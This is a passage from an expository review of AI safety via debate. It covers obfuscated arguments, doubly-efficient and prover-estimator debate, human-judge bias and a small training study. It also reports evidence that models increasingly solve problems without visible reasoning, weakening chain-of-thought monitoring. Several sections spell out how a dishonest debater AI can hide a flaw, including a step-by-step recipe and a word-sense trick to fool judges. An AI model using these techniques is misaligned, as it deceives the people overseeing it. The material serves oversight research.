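Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a leaf to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable. A calculation with a logarithmic score, a standard way of rewarding accurate probabilities, gives about the same figure. A debater who says 99.9% instead of 96% scores about 0.04 higher if the claim is true and about 3.7 lower if it is false. By the judge's own estimate, 99.9% therefore has the higher expected score only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure of the claim, and few laypeople are that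 sure of any claim about icebergs.

### Flaws that neither side can find

When the two sides barely differ on the claims that aren't broken down further, a dishonest debater can hide a mistake among those claims. An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion, and both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can find it.

The liar's argument that RSA-2048 has no prime factors is a simple case, provided that the liar chooses the dividing number X so that the debaters think a factor is about as likely to be below X as above it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the trick by dividing the range into many intervals and having the liar claim that none of them contains a prime factor. RSA-2048 has only two prime factors, so at most two of these claims are false. If there are a million intervals, a judge who checks one at random has at most a two-in-a-million chance of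 catching the lie.

This game is nearly the same as counting primes, where the honest side always won. There, Bob knew which half of the range had the wrong count, but here he would have to factor the number to know which interval to point to.

A liar can build such an argument without any cryptography. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe:

1. Start with the answer to be defended.
2. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong.
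3. Make sure that the subclaim would support the answer, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it.
5. Repeat this for the new claims.

The recipe provably works in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion and A any statement that is 50% likely to be true. The liar claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one claim is false, and finding out which requires finding out whether A is true.

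The liar then splits each claim again. To defend A, it picks another 50% statement, B. It claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, and whether B is true determines which. A similar split works for the claim that A implies F. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 leaves, and exactly one is false.

An honest debater who knows only that F is false can only say that each leaf is 99.9% likely to be true. The liar says the leaf is 100% likely to be true, and a judge who checks it will agree with the liar in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

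A judge can't distrust every argument of this form, because honest arguments can look the same. When an honest argument is long and one mistake could invalidate it, a liar can insist that there is a mistake somewhere without saying where. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Every step the judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, but almost every step will also be right if it is dishonest. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

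The evidence that liars can do this in practice is informal. Barnes and Christiano thought that such arguments could be built for all the physics questions they had been studying. They gave examples for three and saw no easy way to tell them from honest arguments. But in a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said that they had mostly come up with the arguments and judged them by eye, and had not shown robustly in experiments that the trick works. A commenter on the original post asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws, and they had not done so systematically.

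### What an expert can sense but not show

Intuition is often how an honest debater recognizes that an obfuscated argument is wrong. In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes was sure that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. Barnes was fairly certain that the argument was wrong but couldn't identify the mistake.

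The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge. But the researchers wanted the honest side to lead the judge to one small false claim, and a sense that the other side's argument must be wrong somewhere doesn't identify that claim. They didn't want judges to weigh two large arguments against each other, because that is unlikely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

Barnes and colleagues also describe a version of the counting game in which a liar can exploit estimates. Suppose the debaters can count exactly within small blocks but can only estimate larger counts, except for one range of 1,024 blocks whose exact total they happen to know. The liar claims eight more than that total and splits the excess between the two halves of the range, so that each claimed count is only about four above the estimate, which is within the estimate's normal error. The honest debater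 can't tell which half is worse and has to guess. After ten guesses, the debate reaches a single block. At most eight of the 1,024 blocks can contain any of the extra eight, so the chance of catching the lie is below 1%.

An honest debater may also need intuition to defend a sound argument. Suppose the opponent says that the argument must have a flaw but that nobody could be expected to find it. The best answer would be that flaws in this sort of argument are easy to find, so a competent opponent would have found one. The honest debater may know this from experience with similar arguments. If the judge ignores claims based on experience, the honest debater can't use the opponent's failure to find a flaw as evidence that the argument is sound.

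A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was built to hide a flaw. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion would be hard to argue for. So a ban takes away both the answers the honest side reached by intuition and its sense of which arguments to trust, including arguments that contain no intuitive claims.

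That sense comes from generalising from data, which Barnes and Christiano contrast with the step-by-step reasoning that debate suits. But they think a substantial part of what a model knows may be supported by long arguments in which a person could follow each step, even if the model didn't reach its answers that way. For the rest, people would need a way to trust what the model learned from data without using debate to check it case by case.

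Experts, too, often know more than they can argue for. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson 90% sure. An expert's concepts allow a short argument, and the expert may trust those concepts from experience. Without them, the argument becomes much longer, and the expert may no longer be able to see where it goes wrong.

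In principle, even a lesson learned from data could become a step-by-step argument. Barnes gave Filan the example of two debaters who disagree about whether analysing energy or forces works better for physics problems. Both rely on a record of what worked rather than a logical argument. The first debater could claim that the energy method did well on each half of the training examples, and invite the opponent to challenge a half where that was false. About 40 such splits would narrow a trillion examples to one, which the judge could look at.

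The judge could handle forty rounds, but the debaters don't remember how well the method did on each part of the data. Barnes expects an efficient model to have discarded that information and kept only the lesson. If the claimed record is false, the opponent doesn't know which half to challenge, and the liar is as safe as in the RSA example.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) in effect strictly bans intuitive claims. In its simplest form, Alice writes out all the reasoning for an answer in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly more than solving the problem directly.

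Banning intuitive claims defeats the RSA trick because a liar can't write "this interval contains no prime factor" as a single step. It would have to write out the work behind the claim, and trying every possible divisor up to the square root of RSA-2048 would take around 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions, a 309-digit number. The honest side can write out its test and the proof that the test works. When the whole argument is written in small steps, Bob can check each one and find any mistake.

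In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the results. Suppose Alice leaves out one study and estimates a ¾ probability that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to ¾, and otherwise Bob wins.

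Alice gives no argument for the ¾. It is a prediction about human raters that a model would make from patterns in data, and the rules allow it because the judge can ask the raters. So even this strict protocol allows an intuitive claim if it is about what people would say when asked. The protocol does not help with a claim that a study is flawed in a way most raters would miss.

When raters disagree, the guarantee needs many more judgements. The number is fixed for a given kind of problem, but it can be very large. It depends on a quantity K, which measures how far errors in individual judgements can shift the final answer. When K is 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't choose the constants to be practical.

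The more serious limitation is still that debaters must be able to write out the whole chain of reasoning. Barnes and Christiano describe the same limit in terms of complexity theory. Debate reaches PSPACE or beyond if the debaters have unlimited computing power, but if they have only polynomial computing power, Barnes and Christiano think people can trust only conclusions in MA. This class contains the problems that have a single written proof short enough to check quickly, with the help of some random choices. Debate still saves the judge nearly all the reading, but it no longer reaches answers whose full arguments are too long to write.

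*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops similar protocols for a single AI system with no opponent. These protocols also cover computations that consult an oracle, so they don't provide an argument when the model has none.

### The cost of unpacking a hunch

In their 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that all knowledge has, in principle, a form that humans can check. According to a widely held thesis in computer science, any reasonable computer can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so the AI's computation should break down into steps that a person could judge, and the number of steps should grow only polynomially.

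That may still be far too many. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a case where the human-checkable version is about as long as all of the model's training data, but the model has learned a shortcut that takes very little time.

Checking a computation is also different from checking that its result is true. A person could in principle verify every multiplication inside a neural network and so confirm that it produces a certain intuitive answer, but this would not prove that the answer is right. To show that, the longer version would need to include reasons to trust the answer, such as the network's record on past examples. Brown-Cohen and Irving's two-oracle model avoids the problem by assuming that each answer from the AI's heuristics has an expansion that leads to the same answer through human judgement.

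In this model, a debater can get an answer from the oracle for its learned heuristics in one step, but under a strict ban the debater must expand that answer into explicit steps. The expansion may rely on simpler heuristics that also need expanding, so the number of steps multiplies. The table adds further layers to the earlier example of a 1,000-step argument in which every step unpacks into 1,000 more.

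| Layers of heuristics to unpack | Steps if Alice writes out everything | Steps if Alice unpacks only what Bob points to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 billion | 3,000 |
| 3 | 1 trillion | 4,000 |

Recursive debate is attractive because, as the right-hand column shows, an argument of a trillion steps would need only 4,000. But that figure assumes Bob knows which step is false. When the heuristic oracle answers "I don't know", Alice can still write down a definite answer. In the worst case, Alice does this at every step and exactly one of the invented answers is wrong. Bob's heuristics also return "I don't know", so Bob can find the wrong answer only by expanding them all, which takes as much work as the middle column shows.

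A strict ban puts every debate in the middle column from the start. This is safe, but it treats an honest expert whose argument would take a trillion steps the same as a liar whose argument would take 2¹⁰²⁴, since neither can use an argument that is too long to write out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether some protocol could avoid this, so that an honest debater always has an efficient strategy even when no human-checkable argument is short enough to write. Other ideas, some from before 2023, might help with claims that debaters can't argue for in full. They include having the opponent put odds on subclaims, questioning copies of a debater, planting questions with known answers, and turning what a model has learned into text people can read.

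### How much does a ban exclude now?

Nobody has measured how much of a current model's knowledge a ban would cover. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions don't have arguments small enough, or robust enough to a few errors, for debate to verify, but this was an informed guess about future systems. More recent evidence comes from tests of how well models solve problems without writing down their reasoning.

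The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests frontier models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

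*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes AISI's tests with mathematics problems. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI tested solved only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes.

A ban wouldn't necessarily exclude every 40-minute problem. A model that finds an answer without visible working may still be able to write a proof afterwards, and debate doesn't require the proof to match how the model found the answer. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may need to argue for an answer differently from how it reached it. Competition problems are also a favourable case because they have solutions that fit on a page. The ban excludes an answer only if the model can't produce a checkable argument for it, and AISI's figures don't show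 how often that happens.

A model that has to write out its working to solve a hard problem produces much of an argument along the way. If it can solve the problem without writing anything, someone has to ask for the argument separately, and the model may not be able to supply one.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) suggests that this ability will keep growing. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The study found that models get better at reasoning without one as their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, falls. Developers lower perplexity through pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Wang and colleagues stress that their measurements are imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is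 to monitor.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between low perplexity and the ability to work without written reasoning. The post also mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a type of neural network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly.

Reasoning that nobody can see isn't necessarily intuitive, so we can't conclude that models increasingly know things by intuition just because they absorb patterns from data in pretraining. A looped network might work through a problem internally in orderly steps and be able to write them down on request. Tests that don't show the model's working can't distinguish this from a learned hunch. A more direct test would ask a model for a checkable argument for each answer it got right without written reasoning,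 and count how often the argument passed the check.

For some answers, a demonstration can replace an argument. In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a sample debate in which one debater claims to be able to reverse the one-way function that Bitcoin relies on. The opponent supplies test inputs, the first debater supplies code, and the code fails. The judge doesn't need to know how the method was supposed to work, and if the code had worked, it would have counted even if the debater couldn't explain it. So a ban does harm mainly on questions that have neither a short argument nor a quick test, such as whether a plan will have bad effects years from now.

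### Are unexplained answers worth having?

One reply is that people lose little by giving up answers that nobody can explain. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the hope that, whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, the process will end with a human who "fully understood why that answer is correct." People would use the system to reach that understanding and would defer to it very little. Winter (2026) makes a related argument about accountability in *Suspicious Minds*, that advances in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

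This reply is strongest where people can't tell good hunches from bad ones. An unexplained answer that is right half the time is no more useful than the judge's own guess, and a judge who trusts it too much is worse off than one who never heard it. A ban also gives debaters a reason to learn to explain themselves. Barnes told Filan that people may be unable to see their own reasoning partly because they have rarely needed to. A model that wins debates by explaining its reasoning might get better at identifying it. If so, by the end of training debaters would be able to argue for some of the claims that a ban excludes at the start.

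However, debate itself doesn't provide full understanding. As Barnes explained in the same interview, a judge who reads a transcript doesn't see why the answer is correct. The judge sees that it is correct if all the unchallenged claims are true, and trusts that the opponent would have challenged a false one. Someone who rejects every answer that no human fully understands would have to reject most of what debate could add to ordinary checking.

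The reply also works better for answers than for warnings. Suppose that the reviewer of the large software change has seen thousands of similar changes and senses that this one will fail under heavy use, but can't trace the fault. If the author has a tidy argument that the change is safe, a judge who ignores intuition will approve it. The judge can decline to act on an unexplained recommendation and be no worse off than before. Ignoring an unexplained warning means going ahead with something that one of the two experts believes is dangerous. (A liar can invent warnings too, so a judge who always heeded them would block every good change.)

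Barnes and Christiano originally aimed to extract all the information a model has, so that if it recommends a plan because of some consequence, people hear about that consequence. A ban on intuitive claims limits what counts in the debate but not what the model uses to choose a plan. The model can still choose a plan because of an accurate intuitive prediction about its consequences, then argue for it on other grounds. Its opponent runs on the same model and may make the same prediction, but the judge would disregard it.

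## What if the opponent puts odds on unproved claims?

In the debates described so far, an honest debater who sensed a mistake in a long argument had to find it. Prover-estimator debate removes that requirement. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. Alice then has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities. If neither side can locate the flaw in an argument, Alice gains nothing.

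Bob gives no argument for these probabilities, so they are intuitive claims. The protocol allows them but penalizes Bob if they are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in 2025 and released a corrected version in July 2026.

### The rules

Before the debate, the two sides and the judge agree on how subclaims bear on the claim above them. A claim might hold only if all its subclaims are true, for example, or if most of them are. They also fix the number of times Alice will split a claim, d, and a value for stability, ρ. Stability bounds how much errors in subclaims can change the conclusion: if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε. The debate then runs as follows:

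1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. Alice gets a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches Alice's answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination from Bob's list, and the agreed rule turns it into a result for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", Alice scores the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If Alice said "too high", the sign is reversed, and "about right" scores zero.
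5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. After the last split, a human judge decides the remaining claim, and the verdict replaces the random draw in Alice's score. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the facts to be judged, so Alice can't tailor them.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Bob puts a 20% probability on a plan being safe, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob then gives odds on the reasons that together imply a 70% probability, Alice gains 0.5 on average.

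Barnes and Christiano's scoring rule could be applied only once the claim was known to be true or false. Until the debate reaches a claim that a person can judge, this method uses Bob's later probabilities instead.

### One false claim among ten

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. If Bob, her opponent, had to guess which one, he would be wrong nine times in ten.

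As the estimator, Bob can say that the conclusion has a 0% chance of being true and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 10% chance of being false. These odds are consistent with the 0%, because every combination Bob considers possible contains a false subclaim, so Alice can't score on a mismatch.

This is why Bob has to give odds on combinations of claims. If he only gave each of ten claims a 90% chance of being true, treating them as independent would make the conclusion 35% likely, and Alice could profit from the difference between 35% and zero.

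Alice now has to pick a subclaim and say in which direction Bob's 90% is wrong:

| Alice's statement about the 90% | If the subclaim is true (9 in 10) | If it is false (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the subclaim again doesn't help Alice. The subclaim has a 10% chance of containing the flaw. If she spreads that chance evenly over ten smaller claims, Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false, and her average gain is still zero.

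Because the size of the payoffs matters here, a liar who says 100% where the honest odds are 99.9% no longer wins just by being closer most of the time. The liar gains a thousandth of a point in 999 cases out of 1,000, but loses almost a whole point in the remaining case, which cancels the gains.

Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is, as long as Alice doesn't know more about it than Bob does. If only Alice knew that the seventh subclaim was false, Alice could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.9. The protocol therefore assumes that the two debaters have the same knowledge.

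### Why later rounds count for more

The scoring also has to stop Bob from lying about a true conclusion. Bob could deny the conclusion and spread the error across his probabilities for the subclaims, so that each looked only slightly wrong. To prevent this, each round counts ρ times as much as the one before.

With ρ = 4 and two splits, the opening reward is 1/64. The check after the first split has weight 1/16, the check after the second has weight 1/4, and the human verdict has weight 1. If Alice is right and Bob is honest, Alice gets the opening reward and there are no errors left to score.

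Suppose Bob gives the true conclusion a 0% chance. Alice loses the 1/64, but stability limits how much Bob can shrink his error by spreading it over many subclaims. To keep the conclusion at 0%, Bob must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim. To support that error, he must be wrong by at least 1/16 about some claim at the next level. Alice knows the right answers and always picks the claim that Bob is most wrong about.

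| When Bob's lie comes to light | Smallest possible error | Weight | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first split | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| After the second split | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| At the human verdict | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

Whenever Bob goes back to honest odds, his lie loses him at least 1/16 and saves him only 1/64. Bob does best by being honest, so Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/64. In general, the guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1).

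### What the theorem guarantees

Completeness protects an honest Alice. Suppose Alice can correctly answer all but a fraction γ of questions, along with every subclaim that might come up in them, and the argument is stable on all but a fraction γ of questions. Then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

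Soundness limits what Alice can gain by lying. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds Alice's average payoff to at most

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin of error. An Alice who is right on 70% of questions gets at most about 70% of the honest payoff. This holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable and full of subclaims that neither side can answer.

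Bob needs a larger circuit when the margin is smaller. If Alice splits each claim into q subclaims and the question is n bits long, the circuit's size must be on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η², and each gate may query Alice's model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this comparable to Alice's effort because they treat q as a constant.

But the fixed number can be enormous. With ten subclaims, q · 2^(3q) is about 11 billion. To guarantee that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions when ρ = 4 and d = 2, the theorem uses a margin of 1/6,400, which makes the expression about 2 × 10¹⁸ for each bit of the question, not counting the constant that the formula leaves out. The proof gives this as an upper limit, and a trained neural network might produce good enough odds with far less computation.

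The proof builds Bob's odds by repeated correction. Bob starts by treating all combinations of true and false as equally likely. If some test based on Alice's behaviour can distinguish Bob's odds from the truth, for instance because Alice is right too often when calling a certain type of claim underrated, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference. After a limited number of corrections, no such test is left, and Alice can't beat Bob's odds on average.

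But nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The theorem proves that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would still have to find one.

Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so the guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice (the leader) commits to a strategy and Bob (the follower) then chooses his best response. The soundness guarantee holds on average, so Alice might still get away with a lie on a particular question.

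*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every individual question. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. He no longer gives odds on subclaims, so the protocol achieves this stronger guarantee without using his hunches.

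Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed an error in the main theorem of prover-estimator debate, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The earlier definition of stability limited errors in conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the tenth subclaim is true if the first nine are. The new one limits errors in the overall probability of each subclaim. Bob's odds can be nearly right by one measure and completely wrong by the other, because in the ten-subclaim example the tenth has a 90% chance of being true overall but no chance if the other nine are true.

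This matters when pieces of evidence can all be wrong together. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that accompanied the first version, gives the example of an argument in which 90% belief in each subclaim should lead to 95% belief in the conclusion. That can happen when the subclaims are independent. But if Bob says there is a 10% chance that they are all false together, they can't raise belief in the conclusion above 90%. Under the corrected definition, an argument can at best keep errors from growing between the subclaims and the conclusion.

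### Which intuitions this lets in

Bob is penalized if his odds are wrong, which doesn't happen when he only says "I just know this", because Alice gains by exposing an error in the odds. The judge can therefore use Bob's odds without hearing his reasons, provided that Alice is good at finding errors and can lead the debate to a claim that people can check.

This lets an honest debater use a vague suspicion. Barnes was sure that the argument about the two pipes was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, and had no way to use that knowledge under the rules. An estimator could say that the conclusion is false and that one of the steps must be wrong, though it could be any of them.

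Unexplained warnings count for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that software reviewers often struggle to identify a bug but can estimate where bugs are likely. If Bob doubts the code, Alice has to supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if Bob is unsure about any single test. Brown-Cohen and Irving imagine a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function, which is probably full of bugs that even the programmer may not be able to locate. A reviewer who can't point to a specific bug can still put low odds on the code working, and those odds stand unless Alice can show that they are wrong.

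Bob can't use this to veto everything, because denying a true conclusion costs more than it saves when Alice has a stable argument.

Alice's own hunches aren't treated the same way. The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if Alice can answer every subclaim, down to claims that people can judge. Suppose both debaters know from long experience that an answer is right, but neither has an argument for it. An honest Bob might give it a 90% chance, and Alice would collect most of the opening reward. But Bob aims to keep Alice's payoff low. If no chain of subclaims connects the answer to something a person can check, Bob can deny it without being penalized for the lie, and training would teach Bob to do so.

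In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving explains that this requirement also closes a loophole. Debaters could otherwise restate a problem algebraically so that many claims independently support the answer, which would make almost any argument look stable. The requirement prevents this because the debaters would have no idea whether those claims were true.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat the exclusion as a limit on what debate can do. They outline how a developer might argue that an AI system trained with prover-estimator debate is safe to use for AI research. One possible weakness they list is that a system may know some truths only through heuristics learned from many examples. They think such truths may be especially common in AI research, where research taste or a plan can be hard to defend by deduction. Even where an argument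 exists, it might be so large that training would be slow.

In the same comment thread, Pfau proposed a way to test how often stable arguments can be found for this sort of knowledge. Two debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge can't. The debaters argue about whether the proof uses some other theorem. A liar can present a different correct proof, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

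### Honest arguments that still lose

Barnes admired the technical work in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* but didn't think the paper should much change people's views about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also called the title "a bit misleading" and expected it to change. The July 2026 version has the same title, although its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

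The objection concerns completeness. Barnes's original problem was how to tell certain long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones. It was always clear that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes doesn't think the new protocol solves the original examples.

For example, suppose that this time all ten subclaims are true, and so is the conclusion. A dishonest Bob can repeat the honest Bob's earlier claim that exactly one of them is false and it could be any of them. Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion but wrong by only 10 percentage points about each subclaim.

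If Alice's argument has two levels of ten, Bob can do the same at the second level and be off by only 1 percentage point on the claim that reaches the human judge. With the weights for ρ = 4, Alice then gets 1/100, less than the 1/64 guaranteed for a stable argument. With five levels, she gets 1/100,000 instead of 1/4,096, so training would barely reward her for being right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback. Their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, so it errs on the side of safety. They point out that Alice needs only one stable argument for an answer, even if many fragile ones exist, and they think people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough human judgements. A mathematical proof does depend on every step, so they suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate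 for the rest.

Irving replied to Barnes, "I agree with this!" Irving thought studies since the original work had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that researchers needed datasets designed to bring out the problem and more debates between people. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply, and a high standard of success, such as very reliably reaching the right answer. Other studies had tested only whether debate beat a baseline.

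They also left open how often honest debaters lack a stable argument. Barnes conceded that the honest side in the physics debates might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned Christiano's example of learning to translate without translated texts.

Independence is also hard to establish. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing oversight methods, including debate, may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

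Barnes would like a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where an argument's flaw was, if it had one. They would know when counting primes, but not when arguing about the factors of RSA-2048. Barnes adds that even such a protocol might not cover things a model knows without having an argument that people can understand.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a limit on such improvements. If a protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, then checking an argument of d levels takes on the order of ρ^d human judgements. For two levels of ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, so the judge would have to check about 100 claims, which is all of them. The proof lets Alice use any strategy, so the paper leaves open whether a protocol could do better by exploiting the limits on her computing power. What Barnes wants may therefore still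 be possible.

### When the human judge is predictably wrong

The whole scoring depends on the human verdict in the last round, which also has the largest weight. Suppose the final claim is true but people tend to reject it, and Bob honestly gives it a 95% chance. Alice says "too high", the judge calls the claim false, and Alice gains 0.95. With ρ = 4 and two splits, this gain is about 60 times the guaranteed payoff for honesty.

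In a comment on the 2025 post, Charlie Steiner argued that if people systematically believe claims that sound positive and doubt claims that sound negative, Alice has the advantage, because she writes the subclaims and chooses among them. Bob could predict the human answer instead of the true one. But Steiner pointed out that human answers may be inconsistent, so Alice could catch Bob either disagreeing with people or contradicting an earlier estimate.

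Under the July 2026 rules, Bob can escape the second half of this trap. People judge only the bottom claims, and the agreed rule combines them, so Bob can predict the human verdicts and work upwards without contradiction. The debate then reaches whatever conclusion follows from the biased verdicts. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it defines a correct answer as one that follows from human judgement.

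In replying to Steiner, Irving separated the question of whether people would reach safe answers if they could follow every branch of the argument, allowing for small errors, from the question of whether training with debate produces those answers. Systematic bias can make the answer to the first question no, whatever happens in training. Irving called this a big issue and pointed to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an earlier post about finding protocols that can withstand some kinds of systematic error.

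Buhl and colleagues expect random human mistakes to average out during training, but not systematic ones, and they think getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of their safety argument. They suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be wrong. They also describe how Alice could trick a judge without relying on any bias, by using a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next. A judge who sees only one of the subclaims would find nothing wrong, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against switching senses.

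Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in oversight. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests manipulations that exploit such biases in debates about who committed a crime, using six language models as simulated judges.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play both roles. The debates used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Alice split the claim into subclaims, Bob gave each a probability, and Alice chose one to continue with. Two larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and decided the final claim by majority vote over several checks.

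Alice and Bob started as copies of a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds, running three debates per question in each round. They updated Bob every round to bring the probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and updated Alice every fifth round by reinforcement learning. They updated Bob more often to reflect the theory, in which Bob responds to a fixed Alice.

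Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, with occasional brief positive spikes, and Alice's behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Bob's errors still fluctuated heavily, and Alice's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to run 120 rounds.

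In one debate that shows what went wrong in the 3-billion-parameter run, Alice's first subclaim didn't properly represent the original claim, and her second had little to do with the first. Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though he could read the passage.

A capable Alice should easily beat a Bob who always says 50%. Under the protocol's scoring, anyone who can tell whether the final claim is true gains half a point by naming the right direction. Alice didn't learn to do this, which suggests that the model was too weak, or its rewards too noisy, for the incentives to have any effect.

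Guan and Hou describe the outcome as a collapse into uninformative play and blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn. Their experiments don't establish their claim that the failure is structural and not merely a result of using small models. By their own account, they used small models and shallow debates, gave Alice no direct feedback on subclaim quality, and didn't test obfuscated arguments. Alice's behaviour also barely changed, which looks more like a failure to start learning than agents settling into a bad equilibrium. Guan and Hou don't regard the results as a refutation of prover-estimator debate.

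The result does show that sound incentives are not enough to train an estimator whose odds deserve trust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked, and payoffs near zero would have been a correct sign of failure here. A high payoff would be harder to interpret. Unless Bob is playing close to the best response, it doesn't show that Alice is usually right, because she could earn just as much against a poorly trained Bob by exploiting bad odds.

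Guan and Hou recommend first training Bob separately on a cleaned-up set of subclaims until the probabilities are reliable, then restricting the kinds of subclaim Alice can make. They would test deep arguments with hidden flaws only once both sides were learning steadily.

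## How many uncertain claims can an argument safely rest on?

In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover could count on winning only if her argument was stable. Stability also matters when a debater relies on intuitive claims, because some of them will be wrong. Some arguments still hold when a few subclaims are wrong, but others fail if a single one is false.

### Three arguments

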